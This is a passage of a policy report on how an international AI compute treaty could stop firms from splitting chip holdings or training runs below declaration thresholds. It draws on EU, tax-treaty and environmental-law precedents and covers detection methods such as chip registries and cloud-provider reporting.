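A snapshot on 31 December counts 900 chips, so the firm declares nothing. The highest level during the year is 1,400. A rolling total of every chip the firm held at any time in the previous twelve months is 1,500 (the original 600 plus the 900 that arrived). The firm has to declare under either of these last two rules.

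The snapshot is the easiest figure to check, because an inspector who comes on the right day can count the chips. But it misses the four months from May to August, when 1,400 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 5.9 × 10^24 operations. That is almost six times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training. The firm may have had an innocent reason for the extra chips, such as renting them for one project.

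More frequent snapshots leave less time for an excess to go unrecorded. The draft's register, which governments update at least every 90 days, would have caught this firm but could still miss an excess lasting ten weeks. The draft therefore also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the authority's approval. Owners of small undeclared holdings may not rotate chips among sites "to defeat monitoring", but enforcing that rule requires proving why they moved the chips.

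A rule based on the yearly peak doesn't depend on the chips' purpose or the reporting date. The firm would have to keep a dated log of arrivals and departures, because an inspector in December can't count chips that left in September. The rule also catches some harmless overlaps. If a laboratory with 600 old chips receives 600 replacements a week before the old ones leave, its peak is 1,200. Ignoring any overlap shorter than a month would be risky, since 1,400 H100s could perform 1.4 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. It would be safer to ignore only replacements that the laboratory hasn't yet switched on.

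The rolling total would catch a firm that passes its chips to a friendly company and buys more, without ever holding over 1,000 at once. However, it would also catch ordinary replacement. The laboratory's rolling total would be 1,200 even if every old chip left before the new ones arrived, and the old chips would stay in the total for a year. Owners replace AI chips too often for the rolling total to be a good test of who must declare. The duty to declare should depend on the peak, while a high rolling total could prompt the authority to ask where the old chips went.

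A yearly return would reach the authority months late, whichever figure the clause uses. A firm that passes 1,000 on 1 May should have to report it within a few weeks.

### One model, one total

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 operations to the cumulative computation used to train a model, however long that took, so there is no look-back window for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the count with pre-training, the large run that gives a model its general abilities. They treat all later development by the same developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. A developer therefore can't restart the count by giving the next version a new name.

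The total includes some compute used outside the training runs. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute for safety tests, exploratory research, and training the parent model in distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another. This last exclusion leaves a gap because a parent and an imitator that each took 9 × 10^24 operations to train could both stay below the threshold, even though the imitator's abilities depend on both training runs.

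Developers must estimate the total before pre-training starts and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could have taken 1.04 × 10^25. A treaty that allowed the same margin would have to require reports for estimates of about 7.7 × 10^24 or more to catch every model above 10^25. A developer that crosses the threshold can still argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

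The EU amended the Act in May 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October. The amendment did not change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives it as 10^25.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It has no time limit. The law does use a fixed period to measure company size, since its heaviest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

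### Three runs of 4 × 10^24

Suppose developer A trains one model in three successive runs of 4 × 10^24 operations. No single run reaches the EU threshold of 10^25, but the model's total is 8 × 10^24 after the second run and 1.2 × 10^25 after the third, so it crosses the threshold halfway through the third run. Developer A has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this will happen. If it planned all three runs from the start, it knows before the first one begins. The runs would have to be ten times as large to cross California's threshold at the same point.

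The answer changes if A's second run starts from weights, or parameters, published by another developer, B. A's first run no longer counts, because nothing from it is in the new model. B's training counts instead, because the European Commission includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on. The total is then B's compute plus the 8 × 10^24 from A's second run.

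A has to report this total only if it becomes the "provider" of the modified model, meaning the party with the legal duties. The Commission's indicative test is whether A's modification used more than a third of the compute B used for the original model.

| B's compute | One third of it | Is A the provider? | Final model's total | Must A notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | Yes | 9 × 10^24 | No |
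| 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | Only if its two runs count together | 2.6 × 10^25 | Only if its two runs count together |

The last model has by far the most total compute, yet A might not have to report it, because each of A's runs is below the 6 × 10^24 limit, even though together they exceed it. The Commission's test refers to the compute "used for the modification" and has no express rule for a series of modifications. B should already have reported the original model, but the authority might never learn about A's modified versions. A treaty clause should require adding up all the compute a developer uses to modify a model after obtaining its weights.

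If B has not disclosed its compute, A can estimate it for many language models by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments of words in the training data) and then by six. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. A can get the parameter count from the published weights, but not the token count.

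If A can't make an estimate, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. This is 3.3 × 10^24 if B's model counts as a systemic risk, as models above 10^25 normally do, and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. These figures will usually be lower than a third of the compute B used, so A gains nothing by not knowing B's total.

### A separate limit for later training

Scher and colleagues use a fixed amount instead of a proportion. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations and any post-training run above 10^23. Post-training means any training after pre-training, and also covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of their developers had published the weights. Governments could still prevent large modifications to the published models, although they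 can't stop people using them.

The lower limit is much stricter than the EU's proportion. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The draft would ban a post-training run of more than 2.5% of that. Under the EU test, a company could use up to a third, or 1.3 × 10^24, without becoming the provider. However, the draft would prohibit training above its limit, while exceeding the EU's proportion brings legal duties.

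The European Commission prefers a limit set as a proportion of the original model's compute, because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit therefore lets someone modifying a small model use more data than someone modifying a large one. This is unfair to companies that modify large models, but being stricter about large models makes sense in a treaty meant to contain dangerous abilities. A fixed limit also works when nobody knows how much compute the original model took.

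The draft's limits apply to each run, with no rule for adding up successive runs. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 on one model would total 9 × 10^23, nine times the limit. Inspectors would know about these runs, because any run above 10^22 needs advance approval, and they could refuse the later ones. But runs below 10^22 need no report, however many there are. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters, so a government might argue that a series of runs is one process. It would be better to write the limits as totals for each model.

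### How far back to look

A rule could count only recent training instead of training over the model's whole life. If A's original three runs were short and took place eight months apart, no twelve-month window would contain more than two of them. The total in any window would never exceed 8 × 10^24, so A would never have to notify anyone. A two-year window would contain all three. Calendar years would be worse than a rolling window of the same length, because they would separate a run in December from one the following January.

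Short windows also miss slow training. At 40% utilisation, 800 H100s perform just under 10^25 operations in a year. With a twelve-month window, their owner could train one model for three years and reach 3 × 10^25 operations without having to report it. Few companies would want to, since competitors would overtake them, but someone who cared more about secrecy than speed might accept the delay.

The main drawback of a long window is that records are hard to keep. After five years, the engineers may have left, the cloud provider may have deleted its logs, and another company may own the model. A running total of compute would solve most of this problem. The total would stay with the model when ownership changed, and the developer would only have to keep detailed logs for the last few years. An outside auditor could confirm the figure each year so that early mistakes didn't go unnoticed and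 carry forward.

Counting compute over the model's whole life is also more predictable for an honest developer, which only has to add the next run to the previous total. It doesn't have to judge whether two runs belong together, as owners must for successive projects under US air-pollution law. The clause would need to define when a new model begins. The EU's approach, under which a new large pre-training run starts a new model, is sensible.

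Hardware is different because a firm's peak capacity three years ago is a poor guide to what it can do today. A firm that has sold most of its chips shouldn't have to keep declaring indefinitely. A twelve-month look-back period is long enough to stop owners from removing chips from their data halls before a reporting date.

### When each operation achieves more

Any fixed compute total becomes less meaningful as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall, which is the low end of Barnett's range. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations to reach would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later.

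This also distorts totals that build up over several years, because old and new operations count equally. If A's three runs were a year apart and each got the full benefit of better methods, the second would be equivalent to 1.2 × 10^25 operations at the first year's efficiency and the third to 3.6 × 10^25. All three together would come to 5.2 × 10^25, more than four times the recorded total. The real gain would probably be smaller, since later runs inherit the model's original design. Revising the threshold regularly is simpler than adding a clause that gives recent operations more weight, because governments would keep arguing about the weights.

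It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. In the EU, the pressure has been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, but the European Commission hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising the threshold makes sense for a law meant to single out the most advanced models of the day. A treaty meant to track a fixed level of danger would have to lower it instead, so the drafters need to choose between these aims before they write the revision procedure.

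The procedure for changing a threshold also has to be fast enough. The Commission can change its threshold without reopening the whole Act. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

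Even with frequent revision, a training total wouldn't include inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A hardware declaration covers some of this gap, because chips count towards the holder's peak whether they are training a model or running one.

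## Writing the clause and testing it on hard cases

A clause for hardware needs about ten provisions. Training runs need a separate clause because their compute is added up for each model rather than for each holder of chips. The sample wording and numbers below are illustrative.

### A model clause

1. Measure. *Compute is the total rated capacity of AI chips, in H100-equivalents, whether or not the chips are in use.* An inspector can check this by counting, and a firm can't lower its total by leaving chips idle.
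2. Counting unit. *An operator registers every site above 100. A controller declares all its chips worldwide if they exceed 1,000.* The register gives the authority something to check the declarations against.
3. Control. *A person controls chips if it decides what they run, or could begin to do so within 90 days. A state counts as a person.* This covers a cloud provider between rentals, and a government that spreads chips among its state companies.
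4. Attribution. *All of a company's chips count towards an owner with half of it or more. They also count towards an owner with at least 10%, unless a senior officer certifies that the owner cannot direct them.* A shareholding of 49.9% then doesn't avoid the rule by itself.
5. Period. *The total is the highest level in the past twelve months. A controller that passes 1,000 declares within 21 days.* Moving chips out before a reporting date achieves nothing.
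6. Links. *Sites are linked if they share premises, if a network lets them operate as one, or if they have worked on the same training run in the past twelve months.* Any one of these is enough, so an owner can't escape by failing one of several conditions.
7. Presumption. *The authority presumes that linked sites, and sites with common directors or funding, have the same controller.* The authority can see a cable or a shared director much more easily than it can see who gives the orders.
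8. Rebuttal. *A holder rebuts the presumption by showing that nobody could put the sites to work on one job without the consent of an independent party.* This protects neighbours and business partners who really are separate.
9. Minimum size. *A controller may leave out sites with 8 or fewer, up to 50 in all.* Eight is one ordinary server. Without the cap of 50, an owner could keep 2,400 H100-equivalents at 300 such sites and declare none of them.
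10. Backstop. *The authority may count chips together if it is reasonable to conclude that one of the main purposes of an arrangement was to keep a total below the threshold, unless the arrangement really reduced the compute that the holder could use.* This is for arrangements that the drafters didn't foresee.

The exception at the end of the backstop is important. A firm with 1,050 chips that sells 60 to an unrelated buyer to avoid declaring is deliberately getting below the threshold, but there is no reason for the treaty to prohibit this, because the firm has fewer chips as a result.

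### How tax treaties treat divided businesses

The backstop borrows from tax treaties, which let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as a branch or a factory. A building site must last twelve months to qualify under the model treaty of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and six months under the UN's (UN Committee of Experts on International Cooperation in Tax Matters, *Proposed Changes to the Commentary on Article 5 (Permanent Establishment)*, 2020). Storage and other "preparatory or auxiliary" activities don't qualify.

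The OECD's *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* (2015) describes how companies exploited both limits by splitting one business into several small operations that each fell within an exception, and by dividing construction contracts between related companies.

Article 5(4.1) of the OECD model, the anti-fragmentation rule, covers small operations that would otherwise be exempt. Suppose a foreign furniture maker runs a shop in a country, and its foreign sister company runs a small warehouse there to supply the shop. The warehouse alone would be exempt as storage. It loses the exemption under the rule because the shop is already a permanent establishment and the two places perform complementary functions in one "cohesive business operation". The accounting firm EY (2018) notes that the rule also applies when no single place is a permanent establishment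 but the places together do more than preparatory work. In either case, the tax authority does not have to show why the companies divided the business.

A compute clause should copy that last feature but not the rest. The tax rule counts places together only if they are in the same country and their work fits together. Ten sites in ten countries doing unrelated jobs would fail both conditions, even though their owner could put them all on one job next week.

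For construction contracts, the OECD offered a choice between a purpose test and an automatic rule, as EY (2015) reported. If two sister companies each take ten months of a twenty-month project, neither reaches the twelve-month threshold. The automatic rule adds their periods on the site together but ignores any period of 30 days or less, which spares short visits. This exemption has no cap, so a group with enough companies could in theory avoid the rule through a long series of 30-day periods. The model clause includes a cap of 50 for this reason.

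Under the principal purpose test, a company loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless the company establishes that the benefit is in line with the object and purpose of the treaty. The tax authority therefore needs a reasonable conclusion from the facts, not proof of what anyone was thinking. The company then has to justify the benefit.

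"One of the principal purposes" is a low bar, so it would catch a firm with mixed motives. Companies can fairly complain about that in tax, where a wrong decision can cost them a lot of money, but it seems acceptable for a declaration, which costs a firm far less.

Governments added these rules to their existing treaties through a single convention, the *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent Base Erosion* (Canada Treaty Series, 2016). It took effect in July 2018 and had 94 signatories two years later (OECD, 2020). Signatories had to accept a minimum standard against treaty abuse, which most met with the principal purpose test, but they could opt out of the anti-fragmentation rule. The OECD's (2025) list of main changes in the latest revision of the model includes guidance on employees who work from home but nothing on fragmentation.

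Governments can agree on a purpose test and keep it for years. The number of signatures is weak evidence of how much splitting the test prevents, since a company that abandons a scheme leaves no trace. The opt-out is a bad model for compute, because a country that declined the aggregation rule would be the obvious place to put small sites.

### Forests, bogs and a ring road

EU law reached a similar result without a test of purpose. A 1985 directive requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve a project likely to have significant effects, and lets member states set thresholds for many kinds of project.

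Ireland required an environmental assessment for new forests above 70 hectares, and counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years towards that total. The rule therefore had a counting unit, a link between plantings and a look-back window. It still failed because, as the European Court of Justice pointed out in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), different developers could plant next to one another without any assessment if each stayed below 70 hectares.

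The other Irish thresholds did no better. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares, an average of about 4 hectares each against a threshold of 100. No peat-cutting project had ever needed an assessment, which Ireland did not deny. At one bog, cutting began in 1994 below the 50-hectare threshold and had passed it by the time anyone raised the question in 1996.

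Ireland replied that the European Commission had not proved any actual abuse. The court held that it didn't have to, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish law. A state that used size alone, without ensuring that splitting projects couldn't defeat the directive, exceeded its discretion. But the Commission lost on sheep farming because it hadn't shown that grazing more sheep was a "project", and an aggregation rule can only add up things that its definitions cover.

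Madrid's case looks more like deliberate division, although the city denied trying to avoid the directive. The city split the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road into 15 projects, only one of which exceeded the regional threshold of five kilometres. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the same court repeated that splitting a project can't be used to avoid the directive. It told the Spanish court to decide whether the projects belonged together by looking at their geographical proximity, similarities and interactions.

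Both rulings came late. The Irish judgment came almost ten years after the Commission's first formal letter. Madrid approved its road works in January 2005, and the court ruled in July 2008, when the road was almost complete, according to *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment. A compute clause should therefore require the holder to declare before disputing the requirement.

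A compute treaty's central body would need the power to find a country's implementing law defective from the text alone, before any owner has used the gap, and the Irish case also supports giving it that power. The court's concern about unrelated developers applies less well to compute. Fifty-nine strangers clearing land damage the same landscape whether or not they know each other, but the chips of 59 strangers provide no combined computing capacity unless somebody gets the owners to cooperate.

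### Who has to prove what

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) shows how a presumption can work against large companies. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", the biggest online platforms. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain figures, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must notify the European Commission within two months, and can argue that the figures give a false picture. The Commission has 45 working days to reject arguments that don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the company withholds information, the Commission can decide on the facts it has.

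The Act also forbids a company from dividing its services to stay below the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so.

Companies sometimes keep a service off the list or get it removed. Apple notified two services, Apple Ads and Apple Maps, on 27 November 2025 and disputed that they were important gateways, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission agreed with Apple ten weeks later. Meta got its Marketplace service removed by cutting the number of business users to fewer than 10,000, though the decision took more than thirteen months. The Commission can also act when a service falls below the numerical thresholds, without alleging evasion. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, neither of which met the thresholds.

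For compute, the burden of proof could shift between the authority and the holder. The authority would first have to show a link between the sites, such as a network contract, a shared director or a joint training run. The holder would then have to show that the sites are independent, since it has the contracts and administrator accounts that would prove it. If the authority relied on the backstop instead, it would have to prove the holder's purpose.

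Asking anyone to prove a negative is unfair unless they know what will count as proof, so the clause should list the evidence that would suffice, such as separate administrator accounts, separate budgets, and a contract under which neither side can use the other's chips without permission. It should also set deadlines, perhaps 30 days for the holder's reply and 45 working days for the decision.

### Advance rulings and independently run sites

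Before spending money on several sites, a firm will want to know whether they count together. Suppose it has 700 H100-equivalents and is considering a 30% stake in a start-up with 500. Its total will be 1,200 if the start-up's chips count and 700 if they don't. Under an advance ruling, the firm describes the arrangement and the authority gives an answer, which binds the authority as long as the description remains true.

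The Digital Markets Act has a suitable rule for reopening decisions. The Commission can change a designation if the facts have changed substantially, or if the company's information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Under such a rule, the firm in the example would lose its ruling if it had not mentioned a loan agreement that let it use the start-up's chips. National authorities should send every ruling to the treaty's central body and publish it without names. Otherwise a government could attract data centres by privately issuing lenient rulings.

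An exemption for independently run sites works in much the same way, but it lasts longer and so needs more conditions. An officer of the owner would certify each year that the site has its own management and administrator accounts and has shared no jobs with the owner's other sites. The owner would report any change within a week. The exemption should remove the chips only from the owner's total. The site's operator would still register them, so the authority would know where they were if the site stopped being independent.

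### Changing the numbers

Drafters should put the numbers in an annex, because amending a treaty takes years. They also need to separate the power to update how compute is measured from the power to change the thresholds. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can update the method for working out whether a company meets the thresholds, but not the thresholds themselves. A technical body could likewise decide by itself how many H100-equivalents a new chip is worth, but it shouldn't decide how much compute a company may hold without declaring it, because that is a political question.

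The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical body's director-general a thirty-day emergency power to change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster and the limits on research. Either the United States or China could block an extension in the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to fall, perhaps to 8.

Thirty days is short for an emergency change to a declaration threshold. Suppose the director-general lowers the threshold from 1,000 to 500 on 1 March. With 21 days to file, declarations arrive by 22 March, just over a week before the change lapses. With 30 days to file, an owner could wait for it to lapse and never declare. The clause should keep any duty that arises during an emergency change in force after the change lapses. A longer period, such as 180 days, would also give the council time to review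 the evidence, though governments may be reluctant to give an official that much power.

Raising a threshold is never urgent in this sense. It should always need the council's approval in advance, because owners who stop reporting may move their chips before anyone notices a mistake.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the ten provisions exactly as worded above. All amounts are in H100-equivalents.

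| Case | Declared under the clause | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated tenants with 150 each in one hall | 1,500, unless the tenants rebut the presumption | Nothing |
| Five universities with 300 each that train a model together, each free to refuse | Nothing, if they rebut the presumption | 1,500 |
| 20,000 volunteers' home computers, 0.1 each, on a project with a coordinator | 2,000, by the coordinator | 2,000, without home addresses |
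| Cloud region with 50,000 and 8,000 customers | 50,000 by the provider, and arguably by customers too | 50,000, by the provider only |
| Firm with 1,400 that sells 600 three days before the year ends | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The tenants share premises, so the clause treats them as linked and presumes that one person controls all their chips. Each could rebut this, but renting space in the same building would force ten firms to prove that they are unconnected. The amendment drops the presumption based on shared premises once the operator has registered the hall and named who directs each tenant's chips: *Shared premises alone create no presumption between controllers whom the operator has named in the register.* The authority would still see all 1,500 chips in the register.

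The clause makes a worse mistake with the universities. They can rebut the presumption because none of them can use all five machines without the others' consent, even though all five have consented and are training one model. Ten companies could do the same to avoid declaring. The rebuttal should be unavailable to anyone who has joined in the training: *No holder may rebut the presumption for sites that have trained a model together in the past twelve months.* A consortium whose members only share a fast research network could still rebut it. The clause should also let the members choose one of them to file for all, with the rest liable if it doesn't. Otherwise the authority might get five declarations of the same 1,500, or none.

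The coordinator decides what the volunteers' computers run, so it controls those computers under the clause. The minimum size doesn't exempt it, because it can leave out only 50. This is the right result, because even at 4% utilisation, a tenth of the usual figure, the 2,000 would perform 10^24 operations in about five months. But a declaration normally says where the chips are, and a list of 20,000 homes would intrude on the volunteers' privacy and be of little use to an inspector. The coordinator should report numbers by country instead.

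A volunteer project with no coordinator is harder to cover. The closest to a responsible party might be whoever publishes the software or starts the training run, and the clause could name them: *If nobody directs a joint training run, the person who started it declares the compute.* If that person is anonymous, no wording will produce a declaration.

The cloud region shows a flaw in the definition of control. The provider should declare 50,000 chips, but a customer with an account and enough money could also begin to direct 1,000 of them within 90 days by renting them. Read literally, the clause makes every rich customer a controller of chips it has never used. The 90-day test should depend on an existing right: *A person could begin to direct chips only if it owns them or already has a contractual right to use them.* The amendment for the tenants deals with the presumption that the customers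 belong together, provided that it treats smaller users as a group so that the operator doesn't have to list all 8,000.

The year-end sale does not avoid the rule, because the firm's peak in the past twelve months was 1,400 and its duty to declare arose when it passed 1,000. An honest seller has to keep declaring the old peak for up to a year, so the form should also have a space for the current figure and the buyer's name. Scrapping chips needs the same care, and Scher and colleagues treat broken chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.

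The clause fails if the sale comes just before the treaty takes effect. A firm with 1,400 chips could sell 600 to a friendly company ten days earlier, and if the clause counted only from the starting date, neither would have to declare. The chips would stay in the seller's total if it had a right to take them back within 90 days, but not if that right began after 100 days. Scher and colleagues forbid governments to break up clusters or reassign chips so that they fall outside the definition. A simpler amendment is to start the count earlier: *The first declaration covers the highest level since the treaty opened for signature.* The Chemical Weapons Convention went back much further, requiring states to declare weapons factories they had had at any time since 1946.

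### A checklist for judging a draft

- Take a holding of ten times the threshold and divide it by place, then by owner, then by time. Does someone have to declare it in each case? What if the owner does all three at once?
- Can a company work out its total from records it already has?
- For rented chips, joint ventures and shared machines, does the draft name the party that must file, and say who is liable if it doesn't?
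- How much compute can one controller lawfully leave out under each exemption, and is there a cap?
- Do any two conditions have to hold together, so that failing one avoids the rule?
- Who has to prove a link, independence or purpose, by what date, and does the holder have to declare in the meantime?
- How many holders who could never assemble a dangerous amount of compute would have to file?
- Would two governments reading the same contract reach the same answer? Are there worked examples, and a body whose reading binds both?
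- Can the authority change a number faster than owners can rearrange their chips, and who can block the change?
- Can a party opt out of the aggregation rule, or suspend it, while staying in the treaty?

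## Finding compute that has been split

An owner who ignores the duty to declare won't report the pieces, so the authority has to find them in other people's records. It needs to know who bought chips, who rents them and who owns the companies involved, and it must be able to compare these records across firms and borders.

For example, a reseller sells two eight-chip H100 servers to each of 90 small companies. None of the buyers has a site large enough to register under the model clause, and the reseller's books show 90 ordinary sales. A company register shows that one woman controls 70 of the buyers. An authority needs both records to find that she controls 1,120 H100-equivalents, which is above the threshold of 1,000. If her companies had bought half of the servers from a seller abroad, an authority with sales records only from its own country would find 560.

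### Chip sales and transfers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry to which chip manufacturers would have to report what they produce and sell. Inspectors would compare the registry with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also require resellers to report transfers, and it suggests giving each advanced chip its own digital identifier.

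Including resellers matters because many buyers never deal with the manufacturer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy from NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Dell, and others from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. The resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think US export officials couldn't feasibly follow every chip through them, and would trace a random sample instead. A treaty could cover more because each government would collect records from its own resellers.

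The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body require chain-of-custody records, which show everyone who has held a chip. It would also forbid governments from housing chips at more sites than inspectors can monitor. This second rule would limit splitting directly, even where every site is declared.

None of this covers chips sold before the registry starts. For those, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a census based on manufacturers' records. A company that bought 500 chips in 2025 would have to show them or name whoever has them now. The census would miss some chips, and governments might get companies to falsify records, but the census would still leave much less compute unaccounted for.

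The authority also has to check that chips are at their recorded locations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office. They cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators already replaced about 0.45% a year, so a few extra removals would be a small burden. Because people can fake serial-number labels, inspectors should also confirm that the equipment works.

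### Reports from cloud providers

Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers of rented chips estimate how many operations each customer performed and check the estimate against the hours they billed. A customer using 500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

Providers would report these totals twice a year. That is too slow for a treaty like the draft, which bans training above 10^24, because this customer could finish before the first report. Monthly reports would be better.

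A provider's total for each customer is only as accurate as its knowledge of who the customer is. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters collect the names and shareholdings of directors and beneficial owners in high-risk cases, and a cloud provider could do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises verifiers to assume that a provider's many customers may all be working for one actor. The authority would therefore need to match accounts with ownership records.

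Some firms will prefer not to report a good customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing the reports with shipment records, which would reveal a missing customer file. They also want providers to share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. They rate these audits as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than a trial.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe a two-step method for adding up training compute.

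The first step sorts each job by its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. It treats a job as training if the job exceeds the limits on all three measures or if the customer declares it as training. It treats any other job that exceeds one or two limits as potential training, and ignores the rest. For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 on a job's total operations, so that the method doesn't ignore pieces that are far smaller than the threshold.

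The second step examines every interval between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last. It adds together jobs that ran one after another. It adds jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. A last check combines sequential and simultaneous jobs. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the average speed exceeds a set rate, the method flags the customer for inspection.

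A customer that runs twelve jobs of 9 × 10^24 operations in succession reaches a total of 1.08 × 10^26, so the method flags the customer even though each job is less than a tenth of the threshold. It would also flag a customer that trained twelve unrelated models, because it doesn't check whether the jobs belong to the same model, and someone would have to ask.

The limit on speed is meant to make slow training pointless. Seferis and Fist would set it so that a customer below the limit needs three or four years to train a leading model, by which time the field has advanced. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation.

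The method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs.
- They record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist think the sharing is technically easy, and that the main obstacle is getting different countries to agree on it. They go through the ways of splitting a job and explain why the method would detect each one, but they didn't test it on any provider's records. They describe how to choose most of the limits but don't give figures for them.

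The first assumption suits a threshold of 10^26 much better than a treaty with lower thresholds. If the limit for a single job stayed at a hundredth of the threshold, a threshold of 10^24 would lower that limit to 10^22, which sixteen H100s reach in 18 days. Many small hosting firms could rent out that much. The authority could still collect reports, but from hundreds of firms instead of ten.

Seferis and Fist concede that the method won't add parallel jobs together if they can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. It could instead count all of a verified customer's parallel jobs, whether or not they exchange data, just as the model clause counts all of a controller's hardware. That would close the gap for known customers but would also flag more honest ones.

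Rahman and Tajdari add in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that the method depends on each provider reliably identifying what its chips are doing. This is only partly right, because a large enough job counts as potential training whatever it is. That includes large weather simulations, so poor identification would mean more false alarms.

### Network traffic, chip records and informants

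At the time, Seferis and Fist could cite experiments that had trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers in different places, but they doubted that this would work at the largest scale. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers have since trained over the internet. In his simulations, sites below the draft treaty's threshold each need less than 40 megabits per second, while an average American household can upload at 57. He rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective against both companies and states.

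Kryś and colleagues were a little more hopeful in 2025. They thought the volume and destinations of a site's traffic might reveal parallel splitting, but that this would be difficult unless providers shared information. They also warned that work on identifying customers was moving too slowly.

Rahman is mostly concerned with different owners than Seferis and Fist are. Rahman's evader owns its chips and keeps them at small sites, where no cloud provider has records. His results show that adding up rented compute by customer misses anyone who doesn't rent, though they don't undermine its use for those who do. They also show that a limit based on exchanged data will become less useful.

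Rahman prefers chip registries and rewards for informants. He rates both as highly effective against companies and less effective against states. The ratings are his own judgement, and he works for MIRI, which drafted the treaty he wants to strengthen, but his reasons are sound. Splitting makes training less efficient, so an evader needs more chips in total and has more purchases to explain. His proposed registry would also verify each chip's location by having it respond to a signal from a server in a known place. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. This works only for chips that have suitable firmware and are switched on and connected.

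Informants are useful because every extra site involves more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that technicians would have to visit each site to set it up and maintain it. Rahman models rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

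If each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting the operation, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people but only about 10% with ten. Rewards for reporting would therefore work much better against a huge network than against ten sites of sixteen H100s each, which a handful of people could run and which could reach 10^24 FLOP in half a year.

### Too many holdings just below the threshold

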